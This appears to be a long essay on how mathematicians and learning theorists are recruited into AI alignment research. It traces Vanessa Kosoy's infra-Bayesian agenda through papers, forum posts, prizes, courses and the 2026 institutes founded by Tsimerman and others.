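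Kosoy cites her bandit paper and the COLT paper with Appel in *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), the preprint of her 2026 COLT paper. Authors routinely cite their own work, so the acknowledgements are more informative, and they show ideas going from learning theory into the agenda. Kosoy thanks Moran for suggesting she look into apple tasting, a learning problem in which a grader finds out whether an apple is good only by biting it. Moran also suggested imitating a technique from online learning without realizability.

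*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) studies efficient algorithms for Kosoy's bandits. It uses essentially the same set-up as Appel and Kosoy, in which every arm has a credal set of possible outcome distributions. In the paper, a learner is statistically efficient if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whichever hypothesis is true. A computationally efficient learner must also run in polynomial time, and its regret can't exceed T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the size of the problem's description, for some fixed α > 0.

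That target is lenient. If α is 0.1, regret could reach about 250,000 over a million rounds, ignoring the polynomial factor, compared with 1,000 under a √T bound. Appel and Kosoy ask for √T in their own open problem about reinforcement learning. They note that a polynomial-time algorithm already achieves that rate for zero-sum games if the player can see the opponent's moves. That assumption doesn't suit them because an agent facing the real world can't see which distribution nature has picked.

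The October paper cites Kosoy alongside Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, who work in mainstream learning theory. But its notation follows Appel and Kosoy's very closely, down to the box symbol for the collection of all credal sets, so its authors may well have known the agenda already. The paper is good evidence that people are working on one of Kosoy's problems, but weaker evidence that publication in COLT or JMLR drew them in.

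*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on a part of the theory that Kosoy left out of her COLT and JMLR papers. Its agents use a-measures, which come from the original forum posts and combine a probabilistic part with a fixed offset. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent would have earned a dollar on tails. If it lands heads, an ordinary Bayesian agent forgets the tails case, while an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of it. For the distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.4, the infra-Bayesian agent stores a weight of 0.4 for what happens next and an offset of 60 cents for the dollar it would have earned on tails. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made before the toss.

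This second paper connects a-measures to the academic literature on imprecise probability and explains that the offset separates its method from plain credal sets. Its authors probably learned about the offset from the forum posts, or from somebody who had read them, so LessWrong contributed more than COLT to at least one of the two follow-ups.

It is early to judge the 2025 papers, because a theorist who read the COLT paper that summer had about seven months to prepare a submission for the next conference.

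### Learning with a mentor

Kosoy's work on agents that ask for help has been available for longer. Her 2019 preprint, "Delegative Reinforcement Learning", deals with traps, mistakes that an agent can never undo. For example, a household robot that learns by trying everything will eventually try driving down the stairs. Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent can start again. Kosoy lets the agent hand some decisions to an adviser and proves a regret bound without either assumption.

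Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter presented a related idea in "Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" at COLT 2020. Their agent plans for the worst case among the world models it finds plausible, and can defer to a mentor. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the chance it defers falls towards zero. The worst-case planning resembles infra-Bayesianism, but Cohen and Hutter assume the true environment is among the agent's models.

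In "Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" (ICML 2025), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding disaster in that round, so the payoffs multiply. An agent that is 99.9% safe each day has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 days. They show that, in general, an agent must either keep consulting a mentor at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that ordinary online learning can handle, the agent can consult less and less often while its regret shrinks towards zero.

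All three papers include a mentor or adviser, but Plaut and colleagues didn't necessarily take the idea from either of the earlier ones. Their proof relies on standard online learning and doesn't extend Kosoy's theorem or Cohen and Hutter's. They also didn't need COLT to hear about the problem, because Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, an alignment research group where both Plaut and Cohen have worked.

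### Two better-known results

"Logical induction", the paper that introduced Garrabrant induction, has spread further, mostly as a 2016 preprint. Levine explains that the method uses a betting market, which must price mathematical statements so that no trader who computes in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profit. Suppose the market kept charging 50 cents for tickets that each pay a dollar if a different remote digit of pi is a 7. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who kept selling these tickets would keep getting richer. The market therefore has to lower the price to around 10 cents.

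Besides Appel and Kosoy, those who have built on it include Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, whose 2023 paper "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" extends the approach from beliefs to decisions. Conitzer is an established professor of AI and game theory, so the preprint did reach a mainstream academic, but his co-author Demski had worked at MIRI and could explain the ideas in person. A knowledgeable co-author may do more than a referee to help a theorist understand an unfamiliar framework.

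Alexander Turner and colleagues published "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" at NeurIPS in 2021. Their theorems show that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most goals is to keep more options open. One example is a maze where the left path leads to one room and the right path leads to a junction with three. If an agent's favourite room is equally likely to be any of the four, there is a three in four chance that turning right is best.

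People who worry about AI risk have often cited "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" as evidence that AI systems will seek power. Alex Turner, its first author, came to regret this, because the theorems describe the best possible policy for a goal, and training may produce something quite different. Turner later wrote on LessWrong about sometimes imagining retracting the paper so that it would stop misleading people. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind tried to extend the argument to trained agents, but they were already alignment researchers. Most other citations use the conclusion without building on the mathematics, so the citation count is a poor measure of how many theorists the paper recruited.

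### Levine's invitation to mathematicians

Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, wrote *Math for AI Safety* to recruit other mathematicians. It appeals to what Levine calls the civic mathematician, who chooses problems for the good they might do beyond mathematics. Levine organised the survey by field so that readers can turn to their own. Logicians and game theorists get a section on cooperation between programs, probabilists one on agents, algebraists one on the concepts inside neural networks, and analysts and geometers one on what training produces. The survey uses little jargon, and a glossary explains most of it.

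The four sections contain eight open problems, which Levine intends for working mathematicians with no experience of AI safety.

| Problem | What Levine wants to know | Where the work it starts from appeared |
|---|---|---|
| MAIS-01 | How much longer proofs get when Löb's theorem has a length limit | Journal of Symbolic Logic |
| MAIS-02 | How many experiments it takes to recover an agent's model of the world from its behaviour | ICLR |
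| MAIS-03 | When a standard method finds the separate concepts in a network, and when it merges concepts that occur together | Anthropic's website |
| MAIS-04 | How much performance a network loses if its concepts have to be easy to tell apart | Anthropic's website |
| MAIS-05 | Which of several algebraic methods a network picks when it learns to multiply in a finite group | ICML |
| MAIS-06 | Whether the geometrically simplest solution to an arithmetic task must also be readable | ICLR |
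| MAIS-07 | Whether a measure of complexity climbs as training error falls in steps | ICLR |
| MAIS-08 | How often a network that should learn "go to the coin" learns "move right" instead | ICML |

MAIS-02 is the closest to ordinary learning theory. It starts from a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, which Levine illustrates with an agent choosing between two treatments. In a version with numbers, one treatment cures half of all patients, and the other works only on patients with a hidden trait. To find out how well the agent thinks the second treatment works, the experimenter tells it what share of patients have the trait and gradually raises that share. If the agent switches to the second treatment at 62.5%, it must believe the treatment cures 80% of patients with the trait, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. By repeating this with other variables, the experimenter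 can recover the agent's whole causal model of whatever affects its goal.

The theorem assumes that the experimenter knows exactly how likely the agent is to choose each action. In practice, the experimenter sees one choice at a time and must estimate the switching point from a sample. Levine asks how many experiments that takes. A COLT author has probably answered dozens of similar questions and could start on this one without accepting any particular theory of alignment.

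The MAIS repository, an online collection named after the survey, contains more problems. It also holds research agendas and unpublished manuscripts, and mathematicians can submit solutions, corrections or agendas. Mario Brčić runs a companion collection of machine-checked proofs, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which records verdicts on solutions to the repository's problems. A solution from a mathematician new to the field would be much better evidence of recruitment than a citation. Kosoy could also submit the open problems of infra-Bayesianism to the repository with little effort.

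### What the survey cites

Levine's numbered references show which work reached one mathematician who was looking for it.

| Type of source | References |
|---|---|
| Journal articles | 25 |
| Conference and workshop papers | 24 |
| Preprints | 13 |
| Books and chapters | 10 |
| Reports, web pages and manuscripts | 8 |
| Total | 80 |

None of the 80 references appears to be a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Three are COLT papers and two are from JMLR, all on general learning theory or statistics. The references do include ideas that began on the forums or at MIRI, but mostly as unrefereed papers. Levine cites preprints for natural latents, logical induction and the original theorem about programs that cooperate by reading each other's code. For Sam Eisenstat's theory of how an agent's concepts form, which also has a forum following, Levine cites a manuscript on Eisenstat's website.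 The exception is Critch's theorem, which has a journal reference. It seems that Levine needed a forum idea to be written up as a paper before citing it, but usually didn't need the paper to be refereed.

Levine's method may explain part of this. The Claude model that drafted the sections worked from its own summaries of about 100 AI safety papers, so a forum post was unlikely to be included unless somebody had turned it into a paper.

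Turner's work is an exception. Levine cites Turner's 2022 forum essay "Reward is not the optimization target" in a footnote about whether an AI system trained on a reward will adopt that reward as its goal, but doesn't cite Turner's NeurIPS paper on power-seeking. This shows that a mathematician will cite a forum post when it is the best source for a point. Levine needed the particular argument in that essay, so the citation doesn't show that forum posts do better in general.

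Kosoy's papers are absent too, although the survey has obvious places for them. In the section on agents, Levine complains that the classical theory assumes unlimited computing power, and turns to economics and neuroscience for alternatives. The main theorem in the section on analysis assumes realizability, meaning that the model can represent the true distribution exactly. For cases where it can't, Levine cites a 2012 conference paper by Peter Grünwald and a 2020 article in the Annals of Statistics by Pierre Alquier and James Ridgway. Both address the problem that motivated infra-Bayesianism, using methods that statisticians already know.

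The survey has 21 references from 2025 or 2026, so the papers weren't too new to include. Levine, a mathematician looking for alignment research, may have missed them because they were translated into standard terms. That wording made Appel and Kosoy's result acceptable to learning theorists, but someone collecting AI safety papers has no obvious reason to pick up a COLT paper whose main text never mentions alignment. Levine may equally have seen the papers and found other work easier to explain.

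The number of journal and conference papers on the list also doesn't prove that Levine chose them because they were refereed. A strong result is more likely both to pass review and to be useful to Levine, so refereed papers would be more likely to make the list even if Levine never looked at where they had appeared. Another mathematician would have drawn up a different list.

### What theorists teach

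A course can recruit better than a citation because students have to work through the material. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who works on learning theory and game theory, is teaching "The Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment" in autumn 2026. Roth has published at COLT for years and had two papers there in 2026. He is now also a research scientist at Resolution, which Levine lists among AI safety research organisations.

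Roth's papers suggest how an established theorist approaches alignment. Four of the 48 on Roth's list of recent and selected work have alignment in the title. One appeared at ICML in 2026, one won a best-paper award at an ICLR workshop, and two are still manuscripts. In the ICML paper, "Emergent Alignment via Competition", Roth and four colleagues consider a user who consults several AI systems whose objectives all differ somewhat from the user's. One system might optimize only for speed and another only for low cost, while the user cares about both. If the user's objectives are roughly a weighted mixture of the systems' objectives, competition between the systems can leave the user nearly as well off as a perfectly aligned system would.

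This work applies game theory of a kind Roth already practised to an alignment problem. Roth and colleagues started from the general problem of misaligned AI and kept their own methods, so nobody had to translate an agenda for them. Alignment gained several theorists this way, but their work doesn't necessarily help any existing agenda.

Other courses also draw mostly on well-known work about general problems. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* lists four papers it draws on. Their subjects include cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot has to work out what a person wants while helping them; the off-switch game, which is about whether a robot will let a person turn it off; and debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The cooperative inverse reinforcement learning paper appeared at NeurIPS, but the original debate paper was a preprint,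 so the organisers evidently didn't insist on refereed sources.

In a LessWrong post, *Call for suggestions*, the Harvard theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak asked readers what to include in a graduate course on AI safety. The post mentioned possible lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control, as well as misalignment and loss of control. The course, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), required students to be proficient with proofs, probability and information theory. So forum readers had a chance to influence what mathematically able students would read, whether or not the reading list linked to any forum posts.

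The Iliad Intensive, a month-long, full-time alignment course for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, provides a stronger connection. Its organisers released *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* on LessWrong, with lecture notes and exercises that about 20 contributors helped develop for the April 2026 cohort. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a 60-place graduate course in Toronto, now lists that curriculum as a suggested resource, along with a book by Dan Hendrycks and notes by Roger Grosse, Levine and Barak.

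Material released on LessWrong has reached a leading mathematics institute within months, without first appearing in a journal or at a conference. It was written for mathematicians, with definitions, self-contained notes and worked solutions. Kosoy's agenda has a reading list and long posts, but students who want to learn infra-Bayesianism have had much less of this kind of help.

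## What has brought mathematicians and theorists into alignment

Few people have learned infra-Bayesianism without much help. One of them, Appel, came to it through the forum. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a 2020 post by Diffractor (Appel's username) and Vanessa Kosoy, launched the theory. In it, Appel recalls thinking that Kosoy's scattered posts about "incomplete models" were interesting and deserved a short write-up in one place. When the two worked through the details, the mathematics didn't hold up. Kosoy then found a better version, and after five months' work the short write-up had become a series of long posts. Kosoy originated almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel fleshed out the proofs and typed everything up.

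A refereed paper could hardly have recruited Appel, because no work was ready for peer review yet. The posts' untidiness even helped, because a capable reader could easily see what needed doing.

Gergely Szucs, who has a mathematics doctorate from Stanford, had been working with Kosoy for about two years by early 2025. Szucs posts on LessWrong as Yegreg. An early post on quantum logic came out of a research sprint at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. Later posts cover infra-Bayesian logic and how to interpret quantum mechanics in infra-Bayesian physicalism, the part of Kosoy's theory about agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world.

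Physicalism offers a person with those interests an interpretation of quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics gives the odds for anything an experimenter might measure, but it doesn't allow certain pairs of quantities to be measured together. Kosoy told Filan that in her account every quantity has a value, and the usual odds hold for each one separately. The theory leaves the correlations between them entirely unspecified, and planning for the worst case then determines which correlations matter. She said this reproduces the normal predictions without parallel universes. A mathematician could easily find that more exciting than a regret bound, but neither the COLT paper nor the JMLR paper includes it.

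Kosoy's is the only one of the three cases in which academic papers came first. The work by Schmidhuber and Hutter that she found by chance gave her a way to think about agents, but it wasn't about alignment, and at first she was only curious. She told Petillo that the danger became real to her once she thought about the mathematics, in which an AI's values can be any utility function and nothing makes it care about people. The worry itself came from LessWrong, as did her colleagues, and her own posts there led to invitations to workshops and then to funding from MIRI.

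Nobody seems to have said publicly that a refereed paper brought them to the agenda. Appel and Szucs couldn't have said so, since both were working with Kosoy before her COLT and JMLR papers came out. When Filan asked in 2022 how listeners could follow her work, Kosoy directed them to the Alignment Forum, where she posted nearly all of it, and invited potential collaborators to email her. The first members came through the forum partly because it was the main place to find the agenda. The people to ask now are the researchers who took on one of the agenda's problems in the October 2026 paper on efficient algorithms for robust bandits.

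### Jobs, prizes and courses

Kosoy and her colleagues have repeatedly advertised for people, mostly on LessWrong, and the response gives some idea of how many recruits a forum can supply.

| When | What they offered or sought | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A remote research job at $60,000 to $180,000 a year | Kosoy thanked the applicants without saying how many there were |
| 2022–23 | A $50,000 prize, with a possible job for the winner | One submission, which did not merit the prize |
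| Early 2025 | A six-week online course | A "very promising number" of applications |
| Summer 2025 | Two to four places with Kosoy as mentor | "Modest" interest, then cancelled for lack of money |
| Undated | Money to hire a third researcher at CORAL | $0 |

In *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, Kosoy (2022) advertised a job at ALTER, an Israeli charity, for someone who had already proved original theorems and needed little or no guidance. The researcher would write up results for academic venues, the Alignment Forum or both. Kosoy said she would judge the work by how much it reduced the risk from AI, not by the usual academic measures.

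In *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER*, Kosoy (2022) said hiring was her main reason for offering the prize. Entrants had just over a year to submit a LessWrong post or an arXiv paper containing either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected definition with many natural properties. They were not guaranteed any mentoring. One reader replied that the prize sounded exciting but was sadly far beyond them.

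Other alignment prizes have drawn many more people. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists 40 entries in that competition's first round and 37 in its second, but only 12 and 10 in the next two. A later prize, for ideas on how to get an AI system to report honestly what it knows ("eliciting latent knowledge"), received 197 entries and paid $274,000 to 32 winners. Entrants didn't have to prove a theorem. Kosoy's prize required original research in an unfamiliar theory, with a good chance of earning nothing. A learning theorist who could do that research could spend the same year on papers that were much more likely to be rewarded.

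The 2017–2019 prize helped the agenda indirectly. Kosoy has said that without it she would probably not have written her original essay on the agenda, or would have written it much later, because she dislikes publishing work without substantial theorems. LessWrong's page lists a lack of prestige among the reasons the prize had limited participation and impact, which gives some support to using academic venues.

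The 2025 course went better, perhaps because it required much less of participants. *Announcement*, by Gergely and Kōshin, offered an hour's lecture, an hour's discussion and about two hours of problems each week to anyone with the skills of a university mathematics major. Participants paid $200 and got $25 back for every week they attended, plus $50 for finishing. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, provided the money for refunds. Gergely and Kōshin called the number of applications very promising but did not say what it was. Kosoy later put the recordings online as *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, where one of the organisers wrote that they had no plans to repeat the course.

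The syllabus was mostly the classical theory of bandits, decision processes and what a learner can learn from a limited sample, which a COLT author could have taught. The course therefore introduced people interested in alignment to learning theory, but did little to recruit learning theorists to work on alignment.

Kosoy's mentorship programme had the same bias. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) wanted applicants who could prove theorems and were already considering a long-term career in alignment. Each participant would probably have written an Alignment Forum post explaining one of Kosoy's existing ideas more rigorously. When few people applied, she asked those who had held back why. One had assumed the programme was connected to the online course and put off deciding until after it. Another had wanted to see a list of projects before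 spending time on an application, so Kosoy added some example projects.

She cancelled the programme for lack of funding and recommended the PIBBSS fellowship, where she was a mentor in 2026. Exceptional fellows had a chance of a further paid fellowship at CORAL. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's request for money to hire a third researcher, puts CORAL's spending over the previous year at about $400,000, funded by ARIA, MIRI and three other sources. It lists failing to find a suitable person as one of the main risks, but that risk never arose because the request raised no money.

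Close contact with a mentor can bring people into alignment quickly. Abram Demski, another alignment theorist, reports in *Understanding Trust project update* that two of the four people he mentored in spring 2025 became co-authors of his paper on trust. The paper already existed in draft, and four people are too few to estimate a success rate. But a mentor can save a newcomer weeks of reading by saying which part of a theory to learn first.

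Kosoy has also tried to make the reading easier. By November 2023, so many people were asking her what to study that she published a reading list, mainly of textbooks on subjects from category theory to bandits. A year later she released the lectures she had given to her MATS trainees. The requests came before any of her COLT or JMLR papers, so some demand existed before those publications. One mathematician who had once been excited about rigorous alignment work gave up on the early infra-Bayesian posts, saying it wasn't clear the theory was worth the time to learn without knowing what it was about. Appel and Kosoy now steer beginners away from those posts, which use obsolete notation, and towards *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* by Brittany Gelb.

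News of the agenda did occasionally spread beyond the forum. In March 2022 a LessWrong notice offered a job explaining infra-Bayesianism to a wider audience. The next day Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared it with a chat group for category theorists, labelled "Not category theory". Rogers explained that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could follow. The group learned of the job because one member happened to hear about it and thought the others might be interested.

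### Moving an established theorist

A reader of the 2022 job advertisement asked Kosoy whom she would choose if she could have anyone. Kosoy suggested Maria-Florina Balcan, a leading learning theorist, or Constantinos Daskalakis, who is best known for his work on the complexity of games. Another reader thought she should contact them, since the salary was high enough that any academic would at least take the call. A third replied that both probably earned more already, had tenure and could work with some of the world's best graduate students. They might pass a problem on to a student or work on one part-time, but they were unlikely to resign.

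When asked about hiring Terence Tao, perhaps the most famous living mathematician, Yudkowsky said MIRI would certainly pay Tao to work on alignment if he wanted to. But every adviser Yudkowsky had consulted said that money can't get people at that level to work on problems that don't interest them.

Research on other sciences suggests that money can persuade scientists to change what they work on. "The Elasticity of Science" (2020), by the economist Kyle Myers, examines how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for work on particular topics. Even a slight change of direction took a substantial amount of money, but the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

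When researchers move to a new subject, their papers are also less likely to be highly cited. In "The pivot penalty in research" (2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues analysed about 26 million papers and measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals a new paper cited with those the researcher had cited before. About 7.4% of the papers closest to a researcher's earlier work were among the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with about 2.2% of papers that followed the largest moves. The penalty has grown over five decades. It also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew people into new subjects, so it can't be explained only by weaker researchers moving more.

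By this measure, a bandit specialist who extends Appel and Kosoy's COLT paper hardly moves, because the paper cites the kind of work the specialist already cites. Someone who takes up infra-Bayesian physicalism moves much further. Putting an agenda into standard terms may therefore help recruitment by shortening the move as well as making the paper easier to read. Citations matter less to someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe, and a tenured professor can do without some of them, but the difference between 7.4% and 2.2% could decide a doctoral student's career.

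The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that many researchers will apply for alignment funding when they can use their own methods. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics and learning theory. The project has £27 million in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

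The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT have a grant to apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. The physicist Eva Silverstein of Stanford is testing whether a training method she helped develop makes the results of training more predictable. Neither project requires its leaders to learn somebody else's framework. In terms of the recruitment stages, all three researchers have begun work on an alignment problem without adopting an agenda.

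The contrast with Kosoy's prize, which drew a single entry, doesn't isolate the effect of money, because the Alignment Project also paid people before they did the work, had a government's backing, and offered a much wider choice of topics. But it does suggest that the shortage was of researchers willing to work on Kosoy's terms for an uncertain reward, rather than of researchers willing to work on alignment at all.

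Kosoy, meanwhile, has entered academic learning theory. She wrote her master's thesis under Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who co-wrote a standard learning-theory textbook on her reading list, and is now doing her doctorate in Moran's group. Supervisors have to follow a student's work closely for years, while a COLT acceptance doesn't oblige anyone to do so. Both men are established learning theorists, but supervising her only gives them regular contact with the agenda and doesn't mean they have adopted it. Her studies also put her among other students who know the mathematics and are still choosing what to work on.

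### The mathematicians of 2026

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal and immediately announced he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He planned to join OpenAI. Nichols (2026) reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* that he thought the best place to work on safety was inside a machine-learning lab. In early September he announced he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which is independent of any company.

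Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the same medal in 1998, explains Tsimerman's reasons in his blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). According to Gowers, Tsimerman no longer saw much future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing, and he was very worried that AI could kill everyone.

Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes Tsimerman's concern about AI growing over a decade as neural networks improved. In 2025, a year before he changed jobs, he and the alignment researcher Andrew Critch, who proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem, posted a preprint classifying the ways AI might wipe out humanity. None of these accounts mentions a refereed paper on alignment.

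MAISI will be in the San Francisco Bay Area and begin its first full research semester in January 2027. Tsimerman wants to run it like a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. When speed matters, the institute will skip peer review and publish lecture notes or blog posts. He told Be Giant that "we really aren't interested in credit at all" and that he would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before the institute opened.

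A Fields medallist can easily do without refereed papers, but a postdoc who leaves a semester at MAISI with a set of lecture notes still has to apply for jobs. The institute may manage without referees partly because mathematicians will read a note from Tsimerman's group on the strength of its founder's reputation. An unknown author might still need to publish the same note at COLT to be read.

Gowers joined MAISI's scientific advisory panel when Tsimerman asked him, though he wasn't an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman. He accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be, and because the stakes were so high that he wanted as many people as possible to think about the risk. He presents Tsimerman's argument that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

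Gowers had avoided the subject for years, partly for fear of facing moral responsibilities he would rather not have. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. Gowers thinks this was mainly because he had offered only the objections that occur to people when they first consider the subject. The conversation doesn't seem to have changed his mind at the time. His attitude changed after the invitation, when he decided he ought to think harder about the risk.

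Some weeks later, at a conference dinner, he sat next to Jessica Wang, another mathematician who has turned to AI safety. She gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and he finished it within 24 hours. He had already accepted that he would have to read it for his blog post. The panel had given him a reason to read the book, which then helped him organise his thinking. He remains very uncertain about the risk. He has clearly reached the reading stage of recruitment and has lent his name to an institute, but he hasn't said that he will work on an alignment problem.

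The mathematician who wrote July's LessWrong post about colleagues' gloom had similarly persuaded about 20 people that the chance of an AI catastrophe was above 5%, by making the case when AI came up and recommending the same book. The author knew all of them personally, suspected that the method depended on this, and expected that trying it on ten times as many acquaintances would be riskier and less effective. Another commenter thought that recommending a book rarely works without a long introduction or unusual social influence. Gowers's experience is consistent with this, since he had both a colleague's invitation and a dinner companion with a spare copy.

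Those 20 people had changed their minds about a risk, which comes before any of the recruitment stages. Getting them into alignment research was only a stretch goal for the author, who mainly wanted academics to hear the arguments before taking jobs at AI companies.

Adam Kalai, known for work on online decision-making, is the clearest case of a learning theorist in the 2026 wave. He left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to found the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. He was already working on safety before the move. Aaron Roth, who now teaches a course on alignment, is also a learning theorist, but Tsimerman and Gowers are not.

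RESI hopes to develop the kind of definitions and guarantees for AI that cryptography has for security. Codemakers used to patch each cipher after somebody broke it, until researchers defined security precisely and built systems that met the definition under stated assumptions. Like MAISI, RESI values sharing ideas over being first to publish. It also promises to support the credit and careers of its junior researchers, which addresses the problem MAISI's postdocs may have.

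Kosoy has been making the same comparison with cryptography for years, and both she and RESI want to know which guarantees survive when parts are combined into a larger system. But RESI is setting up its own working groups, on topics it has not yet settled. Three very able theorists came to agree with much of what Kosoy believes about the value of proofs, and they founded their own institute. Her agenda may gain collaborators from the institute, but believing in mathematical guarantees does not by itself lead people to infra-Bayesianism.

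### Whose reasons are on record

Published accounts of how people came to alignment exaggerate the influence of forum posts and famous friends, though nobody knows by how much. Journalists write about Fields medallists, who also have blogs that people read. Forum recruits are easier to find because they tend to describe their path on the forum. A graduate student who comes across Kosoy's bandit paper, likes the problem and spends six months on it has no reason to publish an account of how that happened. If refereed papers mostly recruit people like this, their effect will be nearly invisible in personal stories.

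There is even less record of people who read something and didn't pursue it. The mathematician who gave up on the infra-Bayesian posts is a rare exception, but there must also be COLT readers who looked at Appel and Kosoy's abstract and moved on.

A bigger problem in drawing lessons from 2026 is that mathematicians had a common reason to reconsider their careers that year: AI had become able to prove theorems that would once have made someone's career. Howlett's (2026) feature on the change is titled *The summer AI ate math*. The July post describes incredulous stares in response to explanations of the risk in 2025. A year later the stares continued, but colleagues also asked what they should do now, though the arguments had hardly changed. Tsimerman's first reason, the poor outlook for his kind of research, comes from the same change in AI's abilities. If that change led many people to move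 at once, neither publication nor forum posts can explain much of the number who moved, though friends and invitations may still have determined where they went.

Alarm about AI doesn't always lead mathematicians to work on alignment. In September 2026, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It says that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. The "misalignment" in the title is between the aims of AI companies and those of mathematicians, so the complaint is about the companies' conduct, not about whether an AI system would pursue the wrong goals. Gowers, the Fields medallist on MAISI's panel, declined to sign.

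Tsimerman, Gowers and RESI's founders are not known to have taken up Kosoy's work in particular, but she might still benefit from the 2026 wave. When readers of the July post discussed where mathematicians could be useful, one recommended her agenda, along with ARIA's programme and Resolution, where Roth works. MAISI also plans to teach newcomers existing theories, so its first semester could introduce infra-Bayesianism to mathematicians who have decided to work on AI safety but have not yet chosen a problem.
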